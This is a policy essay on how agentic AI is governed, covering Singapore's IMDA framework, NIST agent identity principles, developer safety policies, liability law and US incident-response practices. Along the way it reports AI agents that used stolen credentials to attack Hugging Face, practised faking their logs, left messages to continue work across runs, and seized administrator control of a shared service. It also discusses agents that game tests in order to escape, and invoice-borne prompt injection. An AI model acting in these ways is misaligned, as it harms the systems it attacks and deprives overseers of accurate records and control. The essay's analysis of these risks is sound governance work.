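Singapore has published guidance specifically for organisations that use agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement at Davos in January, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The guidance itself, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), acknowledges that people do not agree on what an agent is. IMDA, the regulator, instead looks at an agent's autonomy and its "action-space", meaning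 the systems it can reach and what it can do there. Organisations then consider how bad a mistake would be, whether they could reverse it, and whether the agent reads material from outsiders.

The bill-paying agent is risky on all three questions. A wrong payment can be expensive and hard to recover, and an invoice could contain a planted instruction. IMDA's approach would lead the company to limit what the agent can pay without approval, even if the agent's model is weak.

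IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical it is for a person to check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. Dayos keeps the agent away from the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The bill-paying company could similarly let its agent pay regular suppliers, require approval for new ones and bar it from changing a supplier's bank details.

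Singapore has separate guidance for agents but does not claim that they create a new kind of risk. IMDA, the agency that issued it, writes that "the risks themselves are familiar", since agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and language models. The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

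In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its work on agents with a more commercial aim. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) cites the concern that businesses will be slow to adopt agents they cannot trust or connect to their other systems. The programme consists of voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research into how agents identify themselves, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

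An agent identifier lets other systems see which agent is acting and for whom. Without one, an agent may log in to a bank account with its owner's password, and the bank's records will not show which of them made a payment. Chan and others proposed identifiers, along with live monitoring and activity logs, in research that Liu and colleagues cite. NIST took up the idea in October 2026 with ten principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) and summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. The system should also record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every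 principle.

Identifiers work best for agents that follow the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so having their own identifiers would not have exposed them. A log they could not tamper with would have been more useful, since some of them were practising how to fake their records.

### What developers measure and disclose

AI companies' safety policies mostly depend on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. The biology model could cross such a threshold without having any tools, while the bill-paying agent would never come close to one, even if it could empty its owner's account.

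Agency still affects test results. A model that fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking because it needed human guidance might reach it with better scaffolding. A company that tests only the model without scaffolding may therefore underestimate what its customers will be able to build.

Policies also differ in when they apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its scope on the Californian and EU definitions of powerful models. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around oversight. Covering internal use matters more for agents, because a model that only answers questions can do little harm inside a laboratory unless someone steals or misuses it.

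Information about finished products is much harder to find. *The AI Agent Index* examined 67 agents available at the end of 2024. Developers had published documentation for 70% of them and code for about half. They had published a safety policy for only 13, results from internal safety tests for five, and results from outside testers for six. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and only 36% answered the researchers' requests for corrections.

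*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), the next edition, covered 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. The share with internal results rose from about 7% in the first edition to 17%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the second edition concentrated on well-known products, whose makers face more scrutiny. Most of the 30 agents ran on models from a few large companies, but a developer's tests of its model don't show what happens after another company gives the model a browser and a customer's password.

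### Proposals to stop some agents from being built

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. They proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Their main reason is that testing cannot show such an agent to be safe. If the agent can recognise a test and has a reason to pass, its good behaviour doesn't show how it would act outside the test. A test realistic enough to fool the agent may give it a real chance to escape.

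Regulators would therefore have to act before the agent exists. Under the proposal, they would define which abilities are dangerous, estimate the resources needed to produce an agent with those abilities, and control those resources. Their estimate could be badly wrong, and better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed.

Companies might also avoid being covered by the definition. Each of OpenAI's agents in July had a single task with an end point, but they left messages that let the group continue its work after individual agents had stopped. A company running such agents could truthfully say that none of them planned beyond its own run. A workable rule would have to treat the agents and their shared records as one system.

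Bengio wants developers to bear the burden of proving that a powerful agent is safe before they build it. Requiring mathematical certainty would probably also block his own design, Scientist AI, because his argument that it is safe relies on two numbers that nobody can calculate. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a lower standard, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. That standard is achievable, but someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and developers should not make that decision when the risk is extinction.

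Weaker rules for agents would be even easier to avoid. If the law covered only systems that act without approval, a company could add an approval button and let customers switch on "approve all". It could also sell a model that only makes predictions and leave customers to write the short program that turns it into an agent. These tricks work less well if the duty falls on whoever grants the permissions, because a business knows whether it has given software the power to move money, whatever the software's maker calls it.

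### Whether existing liability is enough

Opponents of special rules argue that the law already holds people responsible for their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that sold the passenger the wrong ticket.

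In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor who also worked on *The AI Agent Index*, examines how far this approach can go. He compares AI agents to human agents, such as brokers and company directors, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The principal usually knows less than the agent about the agent's actions, has to leave some decisions to the agent, and needs the agent to be loyal. Principals handle these problems by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and punishing breaches of duty.

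Kolt doubts that these methods will transfer well. A bonus does not motivate an AI agent as it does a broker, and a court cannot fine an agent that owns nothing. Monitoring is hard when the agent acts faster than its principal can read and makes decisions that nobody can fully explain. He concludes that agents need new technical and legal arrangements, including ways to make their actions visible and to assign liability for them.

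The law of agency also assumes that the agent is a person. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer was careful, because the employee committed the wrong. An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong in that sense, so the victim may have to show that the developer or user was careless. This would be fairly easy if a company gave the bill-paying agent unlimited access to its account, but harder if a well-supervised agent caused harm in a way nobody had foreseen. Legislators could solve this without creating a new category of risk by making the company liable without proof of carelessness.

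Sector rules have gaps too. Liu and colleagues report that US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. Other banking law still applies, but the bill-paying agent shows that regulators cannot assume existing rules cover every new system.

Liability is weakest as a deterrent against catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a system that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful. The calculation is the same for an agent and for a model that only answers questions.

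### The response to the July attacks

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA responded to the July incidents by publishing ten voluntary practices specifically for agents, aimed at companies that train or test them. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI" because an executive order changed the term federal agencies use.

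Several of the recommendations address what went wrong at OpenAI. Companies should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them, and replace shared equipment after a single use where possible. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the security around them.

The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An unauthorised payment by an agent could be a control incident even if nobody hacked anything.

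However, the definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection. An incident could count if the bill-paying agent ignored its limits and paid a stranger by mistake, but not if an instruction planted on an invoice tricked it into paying. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do tell companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders' reports. Separating the two kinds of incident makes sense for researchers who want to know how often agents misbehave without an attacker, but the distinction matters much less to a company that has lost its money.

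Reports of early incidents may be more valuable than reports of disasters. In June, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared service, which appears to meet the definition of a control incident. If this had been reported then, an outsider willing to act on the report might have stopped the testing two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Embedded evaluators could serve the same purpose. These are outside experts who work inside an AI company and can see what happens before a model's release. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed them in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. An evaluator who saw the June alert could have challenged the advice to continue. Evaluators would be useful whether or not a model is an agent, since they could equally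 check a company's judgement about biological weapons. But their usefulness depends on whether the company lets them see everything and speak publicly, which a voluntary promise may not guarantee.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before training, not only before release. The earlier deadline makes most sense for agents because they can do harm during training, as OpenAI's agents began to do in May. A safety case for a biology model could usually wait until someone outside the company was about to use the model.

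The companies' legislative proposals base regulation mainly on capability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" safety rules. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, a case he set out in June, before the attacks. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is developing much faster than political institutions can respond.

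Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, developers would have their models tested for risks from biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the automation of AI research, according to Quartz (2026). It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Decoder adds that companies would report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. An official system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

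Of the four risks, only loss of control requires an agent by definition, though automating AI research would be difficult without one. The proposal would therefore cover the most powerful agents without defining them. But its financial thresholds would exclude a small company's dangerous biology model.

OpenAI asks for laws based on capability, but the internal changes it had to make were closer to rules for agents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened its test environments, network access and permissions, which limit what its agents can reach.

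### The two systems compared

The table applies each approach to the two systems. It assumes that the agent runs on a small model.

| Approach | Weak agent with bank access | Strong biology model with no tools |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for powerful general-purpose models | Probably not covered | Covered if it is general and large enough |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Not covered when it pays bills | Not covered when it answers biology questions |
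| Singapore's framework for agents | Covered, but voluntary | Not covered |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Below them all | Covered if the developer has such a policy |
| Anthropic's proposed law | Not covered | Covered if the model and its developer are large enough |
| Ban on advanced agents that plan over long periods | Not covered | Not covered |
| Liability | Works fairly well for limited losses | Works badly if the harm is catastrophic |

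The ban would miss both systems because it is meant for a third kind, an agent capable enough to deceive its testers. It cannot replace ordinary rules about payments or biology, and those rules would not stop such an agent.

For the bill-paying agent, the useful question is how much damage it could do with the access it has. An average risk score can hide this. Liu and colleagues rate an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 questions, such as what it may do and whether its actions are reversible. An agent that scored 3 on those two and 1 on the other ten would average 1.33, which looks like low risk. Their method instead rates any system with at least one 3 as high-risk. That is sensible for an agent that can send away all of a company's money, but strict checks for every agent with one high score could cost more than some of them save.

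The same 12 questions fit the biology model badly because they cover its permissions, its data and how many people it could affect, but not any knowledge of how to make a pathogen. A government that regulated only agents would leave this danger to the developer's own policy, so governments also need rules based on capability that apply to small developers.

A highly capable model with wide permissions needs rules that require testing and rules that limit its permissions. Tests can show what the model might be able to do, and limits can reduce the harm if the tests were wrong. Those limits have to apply inside the developer's own laboratory, where OpenAI's agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face.
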